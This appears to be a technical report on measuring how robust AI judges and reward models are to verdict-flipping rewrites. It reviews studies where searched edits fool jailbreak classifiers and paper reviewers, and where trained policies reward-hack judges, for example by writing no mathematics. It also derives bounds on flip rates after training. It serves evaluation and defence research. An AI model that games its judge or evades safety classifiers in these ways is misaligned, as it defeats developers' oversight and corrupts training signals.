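The mathematics used for jailbreaks requires only a yes-or-no outcome and independent tries with a fixed chance of success on each item, and sampled rewrites of a judged answer meet both conditions. The fitted values of α and β and the 1.66-point error don't carry over, so a tester would have to check the fit on judge flips, ideally by sampling some items thousands of times. For a judge used in training, the tester should also fit the distribution to rejected answers alone, because a flip is rewarded only on those.

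The jailbreak results depend partly on judges, because a judge decides whether each attempt succeeded. For one combination of method and target model, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other. Over so many attempts, a judge that wrongly counts even a few harmless responses as harmful can noticeably raise the measured success rate.

### Forecasting the most effective rewrite

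A tester may instead want to know how effective the best rewrite in a very large sample would be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The paper studies how likely each query is to make a model produce a harmful output. Even if no query in a small test succeeds, some have a higher chance of success than others, and the highest chances tend to rise predictably as the number of queries grows.

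The forecasting method gives each query a score of −log(−log p), where p is the probability of the harmful output. It then fits a straight line between the ten highest scores in the test and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each one. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger sample. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the top query by the same factor.

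Suppose a tester draws 1,000 rewrites of a rejected answer and records the probability p that the judge accepts each one. The cutoff for the top 1% of rewrites is p = 0.1%, and the cutoff for the top 0.1% is p = 1%. Between those cutoffs, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of rewrites, the best rewrite in 10,000 would have an acceptance probability of about 5%, and the best in 100,000 about 13%. A judge that samples its verdict would accept that last rewrite about one time in eight, while a judge that always returns the more probable verdict would still reject it.

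Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within one order of magnitude of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

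Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but often tiny. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and checked them for a key piece of information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The method's accuracy therefore varies a lot with what it predicts, and neither error figure is a good guide to how well it would work on judges.

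Using this method on a judge also requires a probability for each rewrite. Typed decision models return one directly. For a judge that writes out its verdict, a tester could use the probability of the word "accept" or estimate the acceptance rate from repeated runs. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text and outputs nothing else, every p is 0 or 1. A test that finds no flips contains only zeros, so there is no trend to extend.

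### Probabilistic robustness

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a standard between average-case and worst-case robustness for image classifiers. They choose a distribution of changes to an image and a tolerance ρ, and they count the classifier as robust on that image if at most a share ρ of the changes cause an error. Applied to a judge, an item passes if

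θ(x) ≤ ρ,

and the judge's score is the share of items that pass. This score reflects the spread of θ. With ρ = 0.001, the three judges in the table score 0%, 99% and 66%, although their average-case invariance is identical.

If an item passes, its flip rate is at most ρ, so the chance that at least one of N independent tries flips its verdict is at most 1 − (1 − ρ)^N, which is never more than Nρ. A developer can therefore choose ρ to suit the number of tries. For eight tries, the size of a typical GRPO group, keeping the chance of a flip below 5% requires a ρ of at most about 0.6%. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that one item meets this standard takes about 470 rewrites without a flip.

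Certifying a whole test set takes more rewrites per item, because at 95% confidence per item, about 50 of 1,000 items could pass even if every one had a θ just above ρ. To be 95% confident that no such item passes, the tester needs about 10/ρ clean rewrites per item instead of 3/ρ, or more than 1.5 million verdicts in total in the eight-try example. Estimating the share of passing items from a fitted Beta distribution takes far fewer verdicts, but the estimate depends on the assumed shape.

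Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare changes cause most of the difficulty in worst-case training, so a classifier can perform better if its developers accept failures on them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their training method beat the alternatives by six percentage points when the test required robustness to 99% of changes. Ignoring rare changes makes sense when variation is accidental, as with typos or word choice, but less so when something is searching for flips, because the search may find exactly the share ρ of changes that the standard ignores. Even setting ρ to zero doesn't give worst-case invariance, because the standard still leaves out rewrites that D never produces.

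### Future tries must come from the same distribution

The rule of three, the beta-binomial estimate, the extreme-value forecast and probabilistic robustness all assume that future tries come from the distribution the tester sampled. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted parameters may change if the set of requests changes. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which one attempt informs the next, such as repairing code after seeing an error message or revising a jailbreak after a refusal. In directed search, the chance of success can rise from one try to the next, so 1 − (1 − θ)^N can greatly understate the risk.

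More sampling from D doesn't remove this limitation. Three million random typos without a flip would put the flip rate for typos below one in a million, but wouldn't bound the flip rate for the answer-format swap that Wu and colleagues tested.

The same problem arises when D can produce the harmful pattern but rarely does. Suppose a pattern always flips a rejected answer to accepted and appears in one of every million sampled rewrites. A thousand samples from D have about a 0.1% chance of including it. If a policy writes the pattern in one of every hundred answers, whether by default or because training has already rewarded it, a thousand answers are almost certain to include it.

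## Experiments that search for rewrites that flip the verdict

Directed search uses the judge's earlier responses, so it can find flips that random sampling would almost never produce. Its speed depends on what those responses show about the rewrites that didn't flip the verdict.

### A flip that needs six particular words

Suppose a judge rejects an answer that contains 20 replaceable words. Each has five interchangeable versions, counting the original, which allows 5^20, or about 95 trillion, rewrites. The verdict flips only if six of the 20 slots hold particular words. A tester who fills every slot at random gets all six right with probability

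(1/5)^6 = 1/15,625.

A test of 1,000 random rewrites would have a 94% chance of finding no flip.

Now suppose the judge also returns an additive score, meaning each slot contributes to it separately. Each of the six words adds one point, and the judge accepts the answer at six points. A search can score the original answer, try the other four words in the first slot, keep whichever word scores highest, and move on to the next slot. After 1 + 20 × 4 = 81 queries, the search has found all six words and flipped the verdict. With 81 random rewrites, the chance of a flip would be about 0.5%.

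The search is faster because the score lets it solve each slot separately, so the total number of queries is the sum of those for each slot, whereas the odds against a random rewrite multiply with each slot. This works even if the score isn't perfectly additive. If the six words only earned points in pairs, changing one slot at a time wouldn't help, but trying every pair of slots would take only about 3,000 queries.

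If the judge returns only its verdict, the search loses this advantage. A rewrite with five of the six words gets the same rejection as a rewrite with none, so the verdicts don't show whether the search is getting closer. Each query tests one of the 15,625 combinations in the six slots that matter, and no method is guaranteed to find the right one in fewer than 15,625 queries. Feedback becomes useful again after the first flip, when 20 more queries, each changing one word, are enough to identify the six words the flip depends on.

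Answers whose verdicts are easier to flip can also help the search flip harder ones. Suppose the judge rewards the same words in every answer, and another rejected answer needs only two of them. A random rewrite of that answer has a one in 25 chance of success. If the search then uses those two words in the harder answer, the chance of success there rises from one in 15,625 to one in 625.

### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

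Years before AI judges became common, researchers compared how image classifiers respond to random changes and to changes found by search. This work is historical background, not evidence about current judges, but it includes a theory of the gap between the two responses and a case in which researchers could check every allowed change.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, treat an image as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each number that describes it. The classifier's decision boundary divides this space into regions with different labels. If the nearest boundary is at distance r, the best change a search could find to alter the label has size r. A change in a random direction usually has to be about √d times as large, because only the part that points toward the boundary helps to cross it, and that part is typically about 1/√d of the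 change. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072, so random noise would have to be roughly 55 times as large as the best searched change.

The proof covers flat boundaries and curved ones that don't bend too sharply. It also covers a search restricted to m randomly chosen dimensions out of d, which needs a change about √(d/m) times the minimum size. With 1% of the dimensions, that is about ten times the minimum, so even a very restricted search is much more effective than random noise. The formula doesn't apply directly to text, where a rewrite replaces whole words and has no obvious distance or direction.

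Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width or height. They compared random changes with a grid search that tried all 775 combinations of 31 rotations and 25 shifts. These are the accuracies of classifiers with standard training:

| Images | Unchanged | One random change | Worst of ten random changes | Gradient search | Worst change on the grid |
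|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99% | 94% | 73% | 80% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 93% | 61% | 20% | 63% | 3% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 76% | 63% | 48% | 63% | 31% |

A test on randomly sampled small rotations and shifts would have put an MNIST classifier's accuracy at 94%, but for about three-quarters of the images, some small rotation and shift made it wrong. On ImageNet, training on random rotations and shifts raised accuracy under a random one from 63% to 69%, but accuracy under the worst one on a grid of them rose only from 31% to 33%.

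The gradient search took 200 steps, each in the direction that most increased the classifier's error, but did worse than ten random tries. Engstrom and colleagues traced this to the many small peaks in the error, where such a search gets stuck. Feedback speeds up a search only if small improvements lead toward a flip.

### Judges under fixed edits and under search

The closest equivalent for judges is Kaneko (2026), *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, which gives sampling and search the same number of rewrites. It tests AI models that review scientific papers. A second model paraphrased only the abstract, either without feedback (sampling) or with access to the scores of its earlier paraphrases (search). For papers in the format of the ICLR conference, where reviewers score from 0 to 10, the originals averaged 4.2 and the paraphrases without feedback averaged 4.6. Paraphrases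 with feedback averaged between 5.2 and 6.4, depending mainly on which model did the paraphrasing. Three annotators rated how well 64 of the abstracts preserved the original meaning, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two methods.

All of these papers had originally received less than half of the maximum score. That makes the result more relevant to training, since a policy gains from flips on answers that the judge would otherwise reject.

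In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) ran a similar comparison on Jev, a typed decision model. They began with 216 questions that Jev had answered correctly and added comments from an outside party to the text it was judging. Repeating the query changed 1.4% of the decisions, and so did adding a neutral comment. A fixed comment that endorsed a wrong answer changed 17.1%. A search for persuasive comments that added no new facts changed 34.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 28.7% to 41.3%.

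The difference was clearest on yes-or-no reading questions. The fixed comment flipped none of about 90 decisions, while the search flipped 22%. A tester who tried only the fixed comment could have used the rule of three to conclude that it would flip fewer than 4% of such decisions. That would have been correct for the fixed comment but a poor guide to the effect of other comments.

Safety judges can show an even larger gap. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) took responses that both human annotators and the judge had labeled harmful, then added harmless material without altering the harmful text. One of the judges was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to detect harmful responses. Of its verdicts, 3.4% flipped under at least one of four fixed surface edits. A guided search over a fixed library of such edits flipped one of 15 (6.7%). An optimization that used the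 classifier's weights flipped 21 of 30 (70%, 95% confidence interval 54% to 86%).

Some judges fail without any search. Gao also tested three general-purpose chat models as judges, and the fixed edits flipped 57%, 83% and 100% of their correct detections. The 100% figure comes from only 16 cases, because that model had recognized very few of the harmful responses before the edits.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful. They compared neutral changes of style with additions they designed by hand to mislead a judge. The judge WildGuard missed 2% of the harmful responses in their original form and between 2% and 12% after a change of style. With two of the hand-designed additions, it missed all of them. The researchers chose these edits in advance, so the study doesn't measure directed search, but it shows that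 testing a judge with neutral rewrites can reveal little about how it handles edits meant to mislead it.

The HarmBench classifier, also tested in this study, initially looked fairly robust to the additions, which raised its miss rate from 12% to at most 24%. Eiras and colleagues then varied a single setting, scaling up one of the additions, and the miss rate reached 94%. Neither their original edits nor Gao's had revealed this weakness.

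Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, studied process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They applied fixed rewrites that preserved the reasoning, used gradients to search for short strings that raise the score of a flawed solution, and trained policies with GRPO. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Judge | Average change under fixed rewrites | Score before and after the search | Result of training a policy |
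|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Not tested | 0.24 to 0.95 | Reward above 0.8, accuracy at most 4% |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | −0.02 to −0.04 | 0.29 to 0.35 | Not tested |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | −0.01 to −0.03 | 0.66 to 0.44 | Reward of 1.0, accuracy of 0% |

The Qwen judge passed both tests run before a policy was trained against it. Its scores barely changed under the fixed rewrites, and the strings from the gradient search lowered them. The policy still reached the maximum reward within 100 steps by writing a single introductory sentence and no mathematics. The search had only added strings to existing solutions, while the policy could replace the whole solution.

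### Challenges after the verdict

Two further studies test whether a judge changes its verdict when someone argues against it, with the judged text unchanged. A policy in training usually can't argue with the judge, so the flip rates don't transfer to training. The studies still show that a judge that is consistent when asked again can be easy to sway with counterarguments.

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to compare 100 pairs of responses. Repeating the prompt changed two of the 200 verdicts, and neutrally asking the judge to reconsider changed none. But arguing for the response that the judge had rejected flipped 49% of the verdicts, and claiming that experts disagreed with the judge flipped 74%.

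In another version, Dutta and Moharir chose which response to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict. The flip rate was 19.4%, but the judges moved toward the response named in the challenge no more often than when asked neutrally to reconsider. This version therefore gave no sign that a challenger could steer the judges to a chosen answer. A policy can learn nothing from flips that are as likely to lower its reward as to raise it.

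*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine leading models on 14 judging tasks. Trivial changes, such as adding a random string to the prompt, flipped 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Scripted objections over ten turns flipped 25% to 71%, and a model that adapted its arguments to the conversation flipped 62% to 91%. The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so rates on ordinary items would probably be lower.

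On the first turn, the adaptive model and most of the scripted objections each flipped about a fifth of the verdicts. Repeating the same mild objection flipped almost no further verdicts after the second turn, while the adaptive model kept flipping more through the tenth. Small differences between judges' flip rates under trivial changes were also poor predictors of how they would hold up under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest flip rate under trivial changes, at 2%, but was the fourth easiest to persuade under sustained pressure.

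### Differences between the tests besides search

A gap between the sampled and searched flip rates may have causes other than feedback. The search may have changed the meaning of the text, in which case the new verdict may be correct. Sampling can also produce rewrites that change the meaning, but a search selects for whatever changes the verdict, and adding a new fact is an effective way to do that.

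Wang and colleagues measured this effect by running an earlier search method that was free to add facts. It changed 125 of 221 decisions (57%), but 99 of those changes relied on new facts. Only 24 passed an independent check for added facts and other violations, which reduces the success rate to 11%. The same check reduced the success rate of their own method from 34.7% to 30.1%. Kaneko's annotators likewise found that a search with no requirement to preserve meaning usually changed it. Gao's result is stronger on this point because an audit of 80 flipped responses found that all of them still contained the harmful content.

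Noise can also inflate the flip rate that a search finds, because a search that stops at the first flip gives random variation in the judge's decisions many chances to produce one. Jev changed 1.4% of its decisions when Wang and colleagues repeated the query. If that noise were spread evenly over the questions, 64 queries would produce a flip on 59% of them without any persuasion. Wang and colleagues therefore counted only flips that cleared the decision threshold by a margin, and they reran each successful case five times. Of the 75 successes, 72 flipped again in all five reruns.

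A policy also has less access to the judge than some of these attacks did. Gao's strongest attack needed the judge's weights, and Wang and colleagues' search used the probabilities that Jev attaches to its decisions. A policy gets only a reward, which may be just 1 or 0. But Wang and colleagues allowed at most 100 queries per question, while a single training run can include tens of thousands of graded answers. A policy can also apply what it learns on one question to the next.

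Rewrites found by searching against one judge may also work on others. Averaged over all five conferences, Kaneko's searched paraphrases raised scores from 2.7 to between 4.2 and 4.5 with the reviewer that guided the search, and to between 3.2 and 3.8 with other reviewers. A developer who uses a second judge to check the first should therefore expect it to miss some of the flips.

The largest complication is that the search and the fixed edits often cover different rewrites. Gao's guided search over a fixed library of edits found little more than the fixed edits had. The flip rate jumped only when the attack could build arbitrary strings and use the classifier's weights, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from feedback. Wang and colleagues tested some of these factors separately on 59 questions. The full method flipped 21 to 24 decisions in each of three runs. Hiding Jev's responses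 from the model that wrote the comments reduced the number of flips only to 19, although the search still used those responses to decide which comments to build on. Replacing the four prescribed styles of argument with one generic instruction reduced the number to five.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) shows how much the result depends on the set of allowed rewrites. It searched for short strings that make a judge accept a wrong answer, using only text that has high probability under the judge's own language model, because a policy might write such text. When the string could replace the whole answer, the false-positive rate exceeded 90% in 22 of 24 test conditions. When the string could only be added to the end of an answer, the rate fell to between 27.5% and 58.1% for judges built on Llama models and to 23% or less for those built on Qwen and Gemma. A policy can do either, so the higher figure is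 more relevant to training unless the developer checks that each response contains a real attempt.

Search doesn't always find more flips than a fixed list does. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 survey, reports results from *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which compared many attacks on the same judges. According to the survey, a fixed combination of edits succeeded every time against three open models. An optimized attack also reached 100% on one of them, but it could not have beaten the fixed combination there.

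### Failed searches and proofs

If a search flips a share B of the items, and every successful rewrite belongs to the stated set S, then worst-case invariance over S is at most

W(S) ≤ 1 − B.

The search gives a lower bound on the judge's fragility. For Gao's classifier, worst-case invariance is at most 30% on the cases tested. It could be lower, because the nine cases that did not flip were searched with only a small optimization budget.

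When a search fails completely, B is zero and the bound is uninformative, because it only limits worst-case invariance to at most 100%. The failure may mean that the judge is robust or that the search was weak. The grid showed that the gradient search on rotated images was weak. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, the strings found for the Qwen judge scored lower than the unmodified solutions, which suggested that the search wasn't working well. A tester can check a search by running it on a judge with a known flaw, or by comparing it with the same number of random tries. If a search passes these checks, its failure is stronger evidence that the judge is robust, but doesn't prove it.

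Testing every change in a set gives a guarantee for that set. The image grid results are therefore exact for its 775 changes, but not for the angles between them. Nobody could test all 95 trillion rewrites in the synonym example one by one, but nobody needs to if the score is known to be additive. The 81 queries identify the best word in every slot, and together those words give the highest score any rewrite can reach. If that score is below the threshold, the judge is invariant over the whole set. The proof depends on additivity, which a tester can't assume for a real judge.

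Wang and colleagues prove invariance differently. Their defense runs the judge without the outside comments and uses that decision, so no comment can change the outcome. The proof doesn't show that the decision is correct, and it assumes that the judge always gives the same answer to the same input and that the software correctly labels which text came from outsiders.

A judge can't ignore the policy's answer in the same way, because it has to grade that text, but it can ignore parts of it. If a program removes all formatting from the answer before a deterministic judge reads it, changing that formatting can't flip the verdict, but the policy can still change the wording.

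## What a measured rate guarantees once the policy changes

A tester measures a judge's flip rate on one distribution of answers, and training then changes that distribution. The flip rate can rise even if the judge stays the same, because the trained policy may write more of the answers that flip the verdict. Several standard inequalities give an upper bound on the new rate, based on how much the distribution has changed.

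Let Q be the distribution the tester sampled from and P the trained policy. Let ε be the share of rewarded flips under Q, and let p be their share under P. When a policy writes an answer from scratch, there is no original to compare it with, so the tester uses gold labels to count wrong answers that the judge accepts. The inequalities hold for either count, as long as the judge stays fixed.

### If no answer becomes much more likely

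Suppose no answer is more than C times as likely under P as under Q. Adding up the probabilities of all the flips gives

p ≤ Cε.

If the measured flip rate ε is 1%, a policy that makes no answer more than C = 10 times as likely as before produces flips at most 10% of the time. At C = 100, the bound reaches 100%, so the measured rate no longer limits how often verdicts can flip.

Some methods cap C by design, such as Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced in its 2015 announcement *New paper*. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted distribution by score and picks at random from the top share q, rather than choosing the highest-scoring action. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution. With q = 10% and ε = 1%, at most 10% of the quantilizer's choices are flips. It reaches that limit if the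 judge scores every flip above every other answer, because the top tenth then contains all the flips.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such cap, and a few answers can become thousands of times as likely. The bound still works if these exceptions are rare. The older version adds the share of the policy's answers that exceed the cap to Cε. If C is 10, ε is 1%, and 2% of the policy's answers exceed the cap, flips make up at most 10% + 2% = 12%. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) proves a sharper version that adds only the probability above the cap. If each exception is 40 times as likely as before, a quarter of that 2% lies within the cap, and the limit falls to 11.5%. A developer who can run the model from before and after training can estimate either added term by sampling answers from the trained policy and comparing their probabilities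 under the two models.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection can return a flip only if at least one of its candidates is a flip. If the candidates are independent draws from Q, the formula for repeated tries therefore gives a limit:

p ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 1%, the limit is 8% for n = 8 and 47% for n = 64. The system reaches this limit if the judge scores flips above everything else. If correct answers score as high as flips, the system will often return a correct answer instead.

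When ε varies between questions, putting its average into the formula still gives a valid upper limit, but the true share may be much lower if the flips are concentrated on a few questions.

### A policy K nats away

In reinforcement learning, developers usually track the KL divergence K between the trained policy and the model it started from. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) derives a limit from K in two steps.

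The first step replaces each answer with a label, "flip" or "not a flip". Discarding information can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the KL divergence between the labels is at most K:

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ K.

The second step simplifies this. Expanding the logarithms produces p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is never below −ln 2, and −(1 − p) ln(1 − ε), which is never negative. What remains is p ln(1/ε) − ln 2 ≤ K, or

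p ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/ε).

The same formula holds for averages over many questions if K and ε are averaged in the same way. For ε = 1% and a policy with K = 1 nat, it gives (1 + 0.69)/4.61, or 37%.

A policy can also produce nothing but flips. The smallest change that does this removes all non-flip answers and keeps the flips in their original proportions. Each flip becomes 1/ε times as likely, so the new policy's KL divergence from the original is ln(1/ε) nats. That is 4.6 nats for ε = 1% and 13.8 nats for ε = one in a million.

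The short formula is loose for small movements. At K = 0 it allows 15% flips, although a policy that hasn't moved must still produce 1%. Solving the first inequality numerically gives the exact limits:

| Distance K | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% | ε = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 1 nat | 36% | 22% | 10% |
| 3 nats | 77% | 53% | 26% |
| 5 nats | 100% | 80% | 41% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 100% | 76% |

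More testing improves these limits very slowly. By the rule of three, cutting ε by a factor of ten takes ten times as many clean samples, but it adds only 2.3 nats to the distance at which a policy could produce only flips. To guarantee that a policy one nat away produces at most 5% flips, a tester would have to show that ε is below about four in 100 billion, which would take some 77 billion clean samples. One nat is a small distance compared with those measured in GRPO runs without a KL penalty. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured 5.0 to 15.8 nats in such runs at the point where policies had begun to fool their judges regularly.

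The KL divergence gives such weak limits because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, which grows slowly. The chi-squared divergence, χ², averages the ratio itself over the policy's answers and subtracts one. An answer that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 6.9 to the KL average but 999 to the chi-squared average. The corresponding limit, which Liu and colleagues also list, is

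p ≤ ε + √(ε(1 − ε)χ²).

With χ² = 1, keeping flips below 5% requires an ε of about 0.23%, which a tester can verify with about 1,300 clean samples.

For best-of-n, it's possible to compare all of these limits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives the exact distribution of the selected answer, which implies that no answer becomes more than n times as likely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a family of other divergences, from which the chi-squared figure follows. For n = 64 and ε = 1%, the results are:

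| What the tester knows about the selection | Largest possible share of flips |
|---|---|
| It returns one of 64 independent candidates | 47% |
| Its chi-squared divergence is at most 31 | 57% |
| No answer becomes more than 64 times as likely | 64% |
| Its KL divergence is at most 3.17 nats | 80% |

All four limits are correct, but the last three also cover policies that best-of-64 cannot produce. A developer who knows the selection method should therefore use the first limit.

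### Why the actual share may be far lower

These inequalities limit what is possible, but they can't be used to predict what training will do. A policy reaches the KL limit only if all of its change goes toward making flips more likely. Real policies also change the style and length of their answers and the way they solve problems.

The outcome depends heavily on what else the judge rewards. Suppose that on one set of questions, half of the starting policy's answers are correct and accepted, 1% are wrong and accepted, and 49% are rejected. If training removes the rejected answers and leaves the rest in proportion, flips rise only to 1/51, or about 2%. The policy has moved 0.67 nats, and the KL limit for that distance allows a flip rate of up to 27%. On harder questions, where all the starting policy's answers are wrong and the judge accepts 1% of them, the same training leaves only flips.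 In both cases ε is 1%. Lyu and colleagues describe the risk from a loophole as a joint property of the policy and the judge.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze a simple model in which the limit is exact. The starting policy gives a good answer with probability 1 − ε and one of several bad answers otherwise, and the judge scores every bad answer γ points above the good one. They treat training as an exponential reweighting, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × score) and rescales the total to one. The parameter β is the strength of the training. The odds of a bad answer are then

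ε/(1 − ε) × e^(βγ).

With ε = 1%, the odds of a bad answer start at 1 to 99 and become even when βγ reaches 4.6. At that point, the policy has moved only 1.6 nats. A test on the starting policy's answers would have shown a small average error because bad answers were rare.

They found a similar pattern in an experiment on clinical notes. A Qwen3-4B model wrote notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a judge scored their completeness. The judge overrated notes that invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. The researchers labeled eight of the starting model's notes, had another model use them to revise the judge's rubric, and trained the note-writing model against the revised judge. After 128 updates, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs had risen from 1.6% to 19.8%, while the average quality rating had fallen from 0.651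 to 0.563. These quality ratings came from a second AI judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, rather than from physicians.

In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only two answers to each question, the correct one or the user's, so the effect of training could be calculated exactly. The error rate rose from 3.1% to 37.7% at β = 4.

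### Where the bounds don't apply

All the bounds compare P with Q, the distribution the tester sampled. If P produces an answer that Q never does, C and the KL divergence are both infinite, and ε puts no limit on p. For example, if a judge accepts "{" as a solution, a test on paraphrases can give ε = 0 even though p can reach 100%.

Language models typically give every string some probability, so a policy's KL divergence from the starting model is finite. But even a small divergence can allow the policy to write strings that the starting model almost never writes. If the starting model writes a certain string with probability q, a policy that writes it in a small share α of its answers diverges from it by about α ln(α/q) nats. If q is e^−50, no test would ever sample the string, yet a policy could write it in 1% of answers with a divergence of less than half a nat.

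The more common problem is that a tester's rewrites come from a different source than the policy's answers. Developers measure KL divergence from the starting policy, while the tester may have measured ε on typos, templates or another model's paraphrases. A developer can't use the KL limit to combine the two figures, because the KL divergence from the tester's distribution to the trained policy can be very large even when both are close to the starting policy. Caps on the probability ratio can be multiplied. If no answer is more than five times as likely under the starting policy as under the tester's distribution, and training makes none more than ten times as likely again, then C is at most 50. But a tester can rarely show that such a cap holds for templates or typos, so the simplest solution is to measure ε on samples from the starting policy, with gold labels.

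Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a related result about the quality lost by training against an imperfect judge. The loss is at most β/2 times the variance of the judge's error on the tested answers times a coverage factor. This factor is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under a policy to its probability in the tested distribution, taken over all policies on a path from the one that training produces to the one that a perfect judge would have produced. If testing misses answers that these policies favor, the factor can be very large even when the measured error is tiny. *PoEM* (2026), which uses existing policies to predict the results of reinforcement learning, has a similar weakness, because a rare exploit missing from its calibration set can break its guarantee without changing the coverage it measures.

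A developer could also try to estimate p from the old test by weighting each tested answer by P/Q. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that accurate estimates generally need about e^K samples, which is about 150 at 5 nats and seven million at 15.8 nats. Once the trained policy exists, sampling its answers and checking them against gold labels takes much less work.

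### What a penalty on movement can guarantee

So far, each answer has either been a flip or not. Judges that return a score can also make errors of different sizes, and a small average error can hide a few large ones. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study this for best-of-n selection. They assume that a reward model has a known mean squared error on answers from the starting policy, and ask how far the selected answer can fall short of a good policy's answers. For large n, they prove that the shortfall can grow roughly as

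√(n × mean squared error).

In the worst case, a reward model with a mean squared error of 0.0001 could overrate one answer in 100 by 0.1 points, or one in 10,000 by a full point, and be exact on the rest. A pool of 100 candidates would include an answer with the first error about 63% of the time, and a pool of 10,000 would include one with the second about as often. Raising the number of candidates, n, therefore gives the system more good answers to choose from but also exposes it to larger errors. In tests on grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising.

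In best-of-n, n controls both effects, so caution can't be adjusted separately. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that samples from the starting policy but penalizes chi-squared divergence from it. They prove that its guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of samples grows, and that it achieves the best possible dependence on the reward model's average error. Even the best possible guarantee depends on how well the starting policy covers good answers.

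The usual penalty in reinforcement learning is on KL divergence from the starting policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail completely if a judge's scores have no upper limit. The paper treats a score as the answer's true value plus an error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than exponentially, and light-tailed otherwise. If the scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. When the heavy tail comes from the error and true value is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the starting policy in the limit.

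For example, suppose a score above t has probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them in 1% of its answers raises its average score by more than 10 points, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces scores above one million in one of every 100,000 answers gains as much, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Using even higher and rarer scores in the same way keeps the gain above 10 points while the divergence approaches zero.

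This proves that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. The proof also doesn't apply to a judge that returns only accept or reject, because the reward can't exceed 1. A developer who uses a judge's raw scores can get the same protection by limiting the range of the scores, although this discards real differences in value beyond the limit. Neither using an accept-or-reject judge nor limiting the scores prevents ordinary flips from becoming common, since the limits in the KL table hold for accept-or-reject judges.

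Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit, then the best policy reaches arbitrarily high true value as the KL penalty approaches zero. The tail condition seems to hold for at least some reward models. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for high-scoring strings, but the best one was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. Independence is much less plausible. The error for "{", for example, is large precisely because the answer is worthless. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why other researchers have seen true quality fall during training even with light-tailed reward models.

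Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, don't need independence or a particular kind of tail. They assume that the judge's score and the true reward have a known correlation r on the starting policy's behavior, and that the trained policy does nothing the starting policy could never do. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (judge's gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

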